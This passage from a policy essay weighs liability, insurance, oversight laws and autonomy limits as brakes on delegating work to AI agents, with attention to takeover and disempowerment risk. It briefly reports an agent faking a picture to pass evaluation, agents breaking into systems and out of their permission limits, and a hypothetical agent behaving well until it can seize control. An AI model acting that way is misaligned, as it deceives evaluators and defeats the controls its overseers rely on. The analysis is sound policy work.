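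Using AI for that job can be misleading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a poor 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake a good picture of it. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. A client who relied on such a judge would think the agents were two to three times as reliable as they were.

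Even a high score on the index wouldn't mean that agents could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The research organisation Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models scored 65% on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. In a later round with newer models, none of the six tested met Epoch's standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

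### Why better agents weaken this brake

METR updated its measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), says that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that progress remains exponential on some tasks, but that models are weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

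On METR's original plot, time horizons doubled about every four months. If that continued, agents would need eight months to do at 80% reliability what they now do at 50%, assuming their 50% horizon is four times their 80% horizon. Reaching 99% would take about two years if errors followed the pattern in the table. Agents start from a much lower level on work inside companies and may improve more slowly there, so these estimates are closer to an optimistic forecast of their progress than a central one.

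Firms may drop their checks long before agents become perfect. Suppose each wrong payment costs the insurer $500 and a review that would catch it costs $4. If agents get 2% of claims wrong, leaving them unreviewed costs $10 per claim on average, so the insurer keeps the review. At 0.5%, it costs $2.50, so the insurer drops the review. The cost of ordinary mistakes had justified employing a reviewer who might also have noticed a misaligned agent. The insurer loses that check, even though fewer accidental errors don't make deliberate misbehaviour any less likely.

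Work that needs judgement may stay with people for longer because agents do it badly. But failures in such work, for example in settling back injury claims, are also the hardest to recognise, and poor reliability can only discourage a firm from delegating if the firm knows about it.

### Who pays when an AI system is wrong

The losses an AI system causes other people discourage a firm from delegating to it only if the firm has to pay for them. An early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a normal ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy, which another page of its website explained, didn't allow applications after travel. The airline in effect suggested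 that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot could only give information, not issue refunds or change bookings. The award is also too small to change an airline's plans. If a chatbot saved C$5 of staff time per conversation and one in 1,000 conversations led to an award like Moffatt's, the awards would cost about 81 cents per conversation. The actual cost would be lower, since few people go to a tribunal over a fare.

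Larger cases are testing how far responsibility extends beyond the company that uses the AI. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, claiming that the software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acted on their behalf. In May 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. The court hadn't decided whether the software discriminated, but one developer could face claims over many employers' decisions.

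In March 2026, a judge in the same federal district ordered Perplexity to keep the shopping agent in its Comet browser out of password-protected parts of Amazon's website. Users had given the agent permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon hadn't. An appeals court suspended the order while Perplexity appealed. Neither Mobley's case nor Amazon's had settled who should pay if an agent with valid permission loses a customer's money.

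### Europe's new rules on defective products

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data. A court may presume a defect if one seems likely but the technology is too complicated for the claimant to prove it. Manufacturers can also be liable for later changes they control, such as software updates.

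This gives AI developers a stronger reason to test their agents, but it leaves out much of the harm that agents could do. The directive doesn't compensate companies, or people for property they use only for work. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a customer's loss when the insurer's agent wrongly refuses an injury claim. That customer would have to rely on the insurance contract or other law, and would usually sue the insurer that chose to drop the review, rather than the developer.

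The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those other claims by making it easier to sue those who had used or supplied AI carelessly. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. People can still sue under national law, but they may have to prove what went wrong inside a system they can't examine.

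### Insurance can slow delegation or speed it up

Liability insurers have started to limit their coverage of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI in general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI.

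A firm that loses its insurance cover for a risk has to bear that risk itself, which should make it more careful. But exclusions only have this effect on firms that read their policies and expect to be sued.

Insurers worry most about many failures happening together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of an agent. If the failures are independent, an insurer covering all of them can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than twice that. If every firm uses the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of 100. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Insurers are therefore likely to avoid covering the correlated failures that would matter most for a takeover.

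New insurance for AI has narrow terms. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched insurance at Lloyd's of London that was designed to pay if an AI tool performed worse than it had when Armilla assessed it. If a chatbot had always given one wrong answer in a hundred, another wrong answer at that rate would presumably not have triggered a payment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that requires tests of their security and reliability, and has offered cover of up to $50 million. That might be enough for a company whose customer service agent leaks data, but it is a small fraction of what Robodebt cost.

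Conditions like these can make firms restrict permissions and keep records. They can also increase delegation, because a bank afraid of lawsuits may deploy agents once someone else has agreed to pay. Catalini and colleagues expect insuring the results of AI work to become a valuable business. They want the law to make firms bear the risk of rare disasters, so that careful firms don't lose to reckless ones. Without such a law, an insurer would mainly pay for tests that prevented the claims it expected.

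### Companies that AI systems run

Liability also requires finding out whose agent caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

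Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every action on its behalf would need a digital certificate linked to its owners. The agent in charge could give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $10,000 before a certain date, and anyone dealing with those agents could check their permissions in a public register. The law would eventually require agents that deal with the public to work through A-corps, and require businesses to verify their certificates. Voluntary registration wouldn't be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car would have had no chance to check who was responsible for it.

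Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility by treating its chatbot as a separate entity. An A-corp would be a separate entity, but with an owner and assets that a victim could pursue. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. An owner could still give an A-corp very little money, take out the profits as dividends and let it go bankrupt after an accident. Careful business partners might refuse to deal with such a company, but an injured pedestrian has no such choice. A-corps would therefore need minimum assets or compulsory insurance to protect strangers.

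Fines would also influence the AI systems themselves, which is the more unusual part of the proposal. Nearly any goal requires money and computing power, so an agent that controlled an A-corp would have reason to avoid losing the company's assets in court, whether or not it could feel fear. It would also have reason to prevent agents with different goals from gaining control, and A-corps that failed to do this would tend to run out of money.

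One objection is that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by letting AI systems accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that someone has to receive the gains from automation, and that without A-corps it may well be a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds. People would still have the vote, and could ban AI from critical sectors or limit an A-corp's size until it had a good record.

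This is a fair answer to the objection that A-corps would be worse than any alternative. Requiring human owners also preserves a human right to the profits, and Critch's production web scenario depends on people losing that right. But the answer relies on voters keeping the political influence that gradual disempowerment is supposed to erode. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that owners might reward a successful AI manager by letting it spend some of the company's assets on its own goals. That would deliberately transfer resources to AI systems, and a misaligned system could save up those resources.

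On takeover, they argue that A-corps would let courts see and confiscate a dangerous system's resources, and that other A-corps would help defend a legal order they profited from. The first argument is stronger, because confiscation would work against an A-corp that was still weaker than the state. The second assumes that the other A-corps wouldn't share the dangerous one's goals, but they might if most of them ran on copies of one model.

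### Harms that no one can sue for

No court could enforce damages after an AI takeover, so the prospect of being sued for one would not deter developers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Arbel and colleagues cite, proposes that courts instead award extra damages when a similar but smaller accident occurs. If 1,000 such accidents reached court for every catastrophe that cost $1 trillion, adding $1 billion to the damages for each accident would make developers pay for the catastrophe in advance. This would require courts to estimate a risk that nobody has measured, and developers would have to be able to pay. It also requires the smaller accidents to happen first, and an agent that behaved well until it could take control would not cause any.

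Most of gradual disempowerment would be legal. If the insurer replaces its 200 claims handlers, they may be entitled to notice and redundancy pay, but they can't sue for their lost bargaining power. A school-leaver the insurer never hires has no claim at all. Once liability and insurance had pushed developers to build agents that rarely made expensive mistakes, the insurer would have less reason to employ people.

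## Rules that require human oversight or limit autonomy

Governments can act before anyone sues, either by requiring a person to take part in a decision or by forbidding firms to give AI agents certain powers. The EU and California have mostly chosen the first approach.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the insurer could show that it needed automated decisions to fulfil its policies,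 its AI agents could refuse claims, and a handler would review only the refusals that customers challenged.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to give firms a reason to add a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice made this workaround harder in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

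The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, public benefits and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule their output and stop them. A separate article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

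Nobody has to comply with these duties yet. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. They may never apply to the insurer's claims agents, because the list covers AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that settles claims for damaged cars.

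California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that from 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The act doesn't define "primarily", but once somebody shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system.

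Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025 over what he called "overly broad restrictions" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The new act leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" in successive versions of the bill and deleted "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a driver off from an app (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

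The penalty is $500 per violation. Suppose a proper review of a dismissal takes a manager two hours and costs $120. An employer facing only this penalty would save money, on average, by skipping the review whenever the chance of paying the penalty was below 24%. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which makes skipping the review less attractive.

The act governs how an employer decides to dismiss somebody, so the insurer could still dismiss all 200 handlers because agents are cheaper, as long as a person made the decision. Another new California law, SB 951, addresses replacement more directly. From January 2027, employers that announce mass layoffs caused wholly or substantially by automation must list the jobs and the functions they are automating, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The law doesn't prevent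 the layoffs, but the state will publish summaries, which could help researchers distinguish layoffs caused by automation from cases like Block's, where AI may have been partly an excuse.

### The fine on Uber

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers between 2018 and 2022 if it flagged them for suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while blocked. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which received the original complaint and worked on the case, attributes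 the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber disputes the facts, saying it never permanently deactivated a driver without human review and that only 126 European drivers lost access over low ratings in 2021, according to TechSpot. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber also says it stopped the fraud blocks in 2021 and the ratings-based ones in 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October.

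If the fine is upheld, firms will have a much stronger reason to take Article 22 seriously. The fine is 1.85% of Uber's turnover, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), or about a week's revenue, and the law allows up to 4%. But it came six years after the drivers' organisation complained and about four years after the practices ended. Uber's challenges to two earlier Dutch fines from the same complaint, of €10 million and €290 million, are still pending, PPC Land reports. A firm that saves money by removing reviewers today might reasonably discount a penalty that could take years to arrive.

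In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found, in the case of drivers Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud, that the human review Uber described was little more than symbolic. Adding a person to each decision therefore might not have protected Uber. Courts can examine whether a human review was meaningful, but only if a driver's case reaches court and the company has to explain what its reviewers did.

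### When the overseer can't oversee

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials may use their own judgement, and others demand "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them depend on oversight that people mostly can't provide, since experiments on automation bias show that people miss the errors they are supposed to catch.

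Green's second, more serious objection is that requiring human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed system, because the government can point to an official who makes the final decision. That official may also be blamed for errors that nobody in the job could have caught. If Green is right, a rule requiring human sign-off could increase delegation by making it look safer than it is.

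From 2014, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019. The low rate alone proves little, because the software might usually have been right. But the explanations for it included a lack of time, fear of what supervisors would say and a belief that the computer was objective.

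Employers can also decide that a rule doesn't apply to them. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits for 18 of them. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law. The study covered disclosure, not oversight, but the word "primarily" in California's rule could make violations hard to identify in the same way. Article 14 doesn't yet apply, so nobody can study compliance with it.

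The usual reply to Green is that oversight fails when employers give reviewers too little time, training or real authority to overrule the machine. The best support comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff knew the job and had other information about each family, so the result is much more encouraging for a firm that still has experienced staff than for one that stopped training them years ago.

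EU law has started to include some of these conditions. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as Uber. Under the directive, only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee automated decisions must have the training and authority to overrule them, and the company may not punish them for doing so, a protection that would have helped the Polish clerks.

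The time a person spends on each review is harder to put into law. The directive requires "sufficient" staff without giving a number. Suppose a similar rule made the insurer have a person sign off all 4,000 daily claims. Three people could do it at 20 seconds per claim, but it would take more than 80 at ten minutes per claim. The insurer could truthfully say in either case that a person approves every payment, but the faster review would save the wages of about 80 people.

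A regulator could reduce this temptation by testing the oversight itself. It could plant errors, as Yin and colleagues propose, and require reviewers to catch a certain share of them. This would fit Green's proposal that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and then get public approval before they start.

### The proposal to bar fully autonomous agents

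If people can't reliably supervise AI agents, a government could instead limit how independent they may be. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, researchers at Hugging Face, argue for limiting autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They distinguish five levels of autonomy by how much of a program's behaviour the AI model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
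|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Summarises an accident report |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends a claim to the car or home team |
| Tool call | Which function to use, and with what inputs | Looks up the customer's policy |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and when to stop | Investigates a claim and pays it |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a program to get records from a garage |

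Mitchell and colleagues examine how increasing autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy, accuracy and efficiency. More autonomy can save people effort, but every level also removes some of their control. An agent that can write and run its own code may get around limits its developers set, and its errors can spread before anyone notices them. They conclude that the highest level of autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit to justify them, and they recommend building agents that leave people some control.

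One example is from 1980, when American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People compared the report with other warning systems and recognised the false alarm. This is a good argument for keeping people in decisions that could start a war. But those people had independent evidence to check, which a claims handler who sees only the agent's summary does not have.

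The main weakness of a ban based on these levels is that the levels measure an agent's technical freedom, not what is at stake. An agent that can pay any claim through a fixed payment function is only a multi-step agent, even if it handles millions of euros a day, while one that writes and runs code to tidy a spreadsheet might count as fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues are mainly concerned about code that goes beyond limits people set in advance. Restricting the ban to such code would exclude some harmless cases, but a regulator would have to decide which limits count. Read broadly, the ban would cover coding agents such as Claude Code, which many programmers already use every day.

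A ban could also replace a better check with a worse one. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automatic classifier caught far more of them than human testers did. If a law made firms go back to human approval and they dropped the classifier to save money, more dangerous commands would get through. Some work, such as stopping a fast cyberattack, also may not leave time for a person to approve each step.

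The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports a more everyday worry that employees will respond to restrictions by using AI tools their employer hasn't approved. It cites a Microsoft and LinkedIn survey in which 78% of AI users had brought their own tools to work. The survey shows that the habit is common, but not that restrictions cause it. Pasting a contract into a chatbot is also much less dangerous than running a fully autonomous agent.

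The ban's most important advantage is that it applies to development. Article 22 and California's act protect people from particular decisions, so they barely cover agents that do research inside an AI company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't serving customers or deciding anyone's claim. A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would cover them, if inspectors could get inside the companies to enforce it. California is considering a more modest rule. Newsom has ordered officials to explore whether developers of the most advanced models should have to include a "kill switch", National Law Review reports.

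### Five levers compared

Governments could combine these rules with limits on what agents can access, minimum numbers of human staff, or the automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose. No study has compared all five, so the entries below are judgements based on the evidence on each.

| Lever | Takeover risk | Disempowerment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sign-off | Falls if reviewers have time and skill, otherwise hardly changes | Saves jobs and skills only if each review takes real work | High for careful review, low for a rubber stamp |
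| Limits on an agent's permissions | Falls, because a misaligned agent can reach less | Saves no jobs | Fairly low, mainly setting limits and handling exceptions |
| Ban on full autonomy | Could fall a lot, even inside AI companies, if governments can enforce it | Changes little, since one person can supervise many less autonomous agents | High, because firms lose useful agents and governments must inspect |
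| Minimum human staffing | Falls somewhat, because people can notice problems and take over | Preserves some skills and bargaining power | Wages for staff the firm would otherwise cut |
| Automation tax | Changes little for agents that firms still deploy | Slows the loss of jobs and raises money to share | High for firms that automate, though the state receives the money |

Limits on permissions work even when nobody is watching. Kamil Sadkowski, an analyst at the security company ESET, told Rzeczpospolita that an AI system that analyses an invoice doesn't need the right to pay it, and one that examines a suspicious account doesn't need the power to block it permanently. The insurer could have its agents submit proposed payments to a separate program that rejects any payment above €2,000 or to a new bank account. A misaligned agent might still cheat customers out of small amounts, but it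 couldn't empty the company's account without breaking out of its limits. OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs, so firms would still need alarms.

The handlers would lose their jobs just as fast, and perhaps faster, because the insurer would have less reason to fear a costly mistake. A rule that reduced takeover risk could therefore speed up disempowerment.

The tax has the opposite weakness. In the ten-firm example, it almost halves automation. If the same happened at the insurer, many more handlers would keep their work, but the remaining agents would have the same access to the payment system. One agent with the right password can do great damage, so halving the number of agents doesn't halve the danger. The tax would reduce the danger more if the insurer stopped automating payments, but a firm choosing which tasks to stop automating has no reason to start with the most dangerous ones.

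Minimum staffing is the only one of the five that directly keeps people who can do the work. Suppose a rule made the insurer keep 50 handlers who decide 1,000 of its 4,000 daily claims themselves. If the agents failed, those handlers could carry on with a quarter of the work and train others. A strike by them would also still hurt the insurer. International rules already set a similar requirement for ships, which must carry enough qualified crew. The rule would have to count the claims people decide, not just the people on the payroll, or the insurer could hire 50 handlers and give them nothing to do. Setting the right number for thousands of kinds of firm would also be hard, and the rule would be wasteful where the work is easy to relearn.

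Human sign-off can serve as a compromise, keeping people employed and able to stop an agent, but only when a review takes long enough to be expensive. That is also when firms have the most reason to reduce it to a formality. California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) quotes Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, on employers' growing use of AI to raise productivity and save money. His act requires employers to add a reviewer but does not change that incentive.

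### Moving to laxer countries

How easily a firm can escape a rule by moving depends on what the rule applies to. The GDPR protects people in the EU even if the company serving them is elsewhere, and the AI Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. CNIL notes that the Dutch regulator fined Uber's American parent company as well as its Dutch subsidiary. If the insurer ran its agents from a country with no such laws but sold policies in Paris, Article 22 would still apply.

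A staffing rule or an automation tax usually applies where people work. The insurer could close its claims department and buy the same service from an automated firm abroad, and the country would lose both the jobs and the tax revenue. The government could instead tax insurers on the policies they sell in the country, but it would then need to know how much of the work AI agents abroad had done. Hospitals and building sites can't move so easily. Firms can also avoid a rule without moving, for example by hiring contractors, whom California's act doesn't protect.

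For takeover risk, where developers are located matters more than where their customers are. Limits on AI agents' permissions in European companies would help protect those companies' systems, but wouldn't restrain a misaligned agent that a developer was testing in a country without such rules. An agreement to reduce takeover risk would need to include every country with a leading developer. That is difficult, but there are only a few such countries, whereas an agreement to slow job losses would have to cover nearly every economy.

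Governments face competitive pressure too. Critch imagined countries loosening their rules to attract automated firms, and the EU postponed its oversight duties before they had applied. The EU wanted to reduce the burden of regulation on European business, but the delay isn't clear proof of such a race, because the technical standards that companies needed also weren't ready. California, by contrast, passed its act even though several leading AI companies are based there. The act restricts how employers dismiss people and doesn't limit the agents those companies build, so it put much less of the state's business at risk than a ban on full autonomy would.
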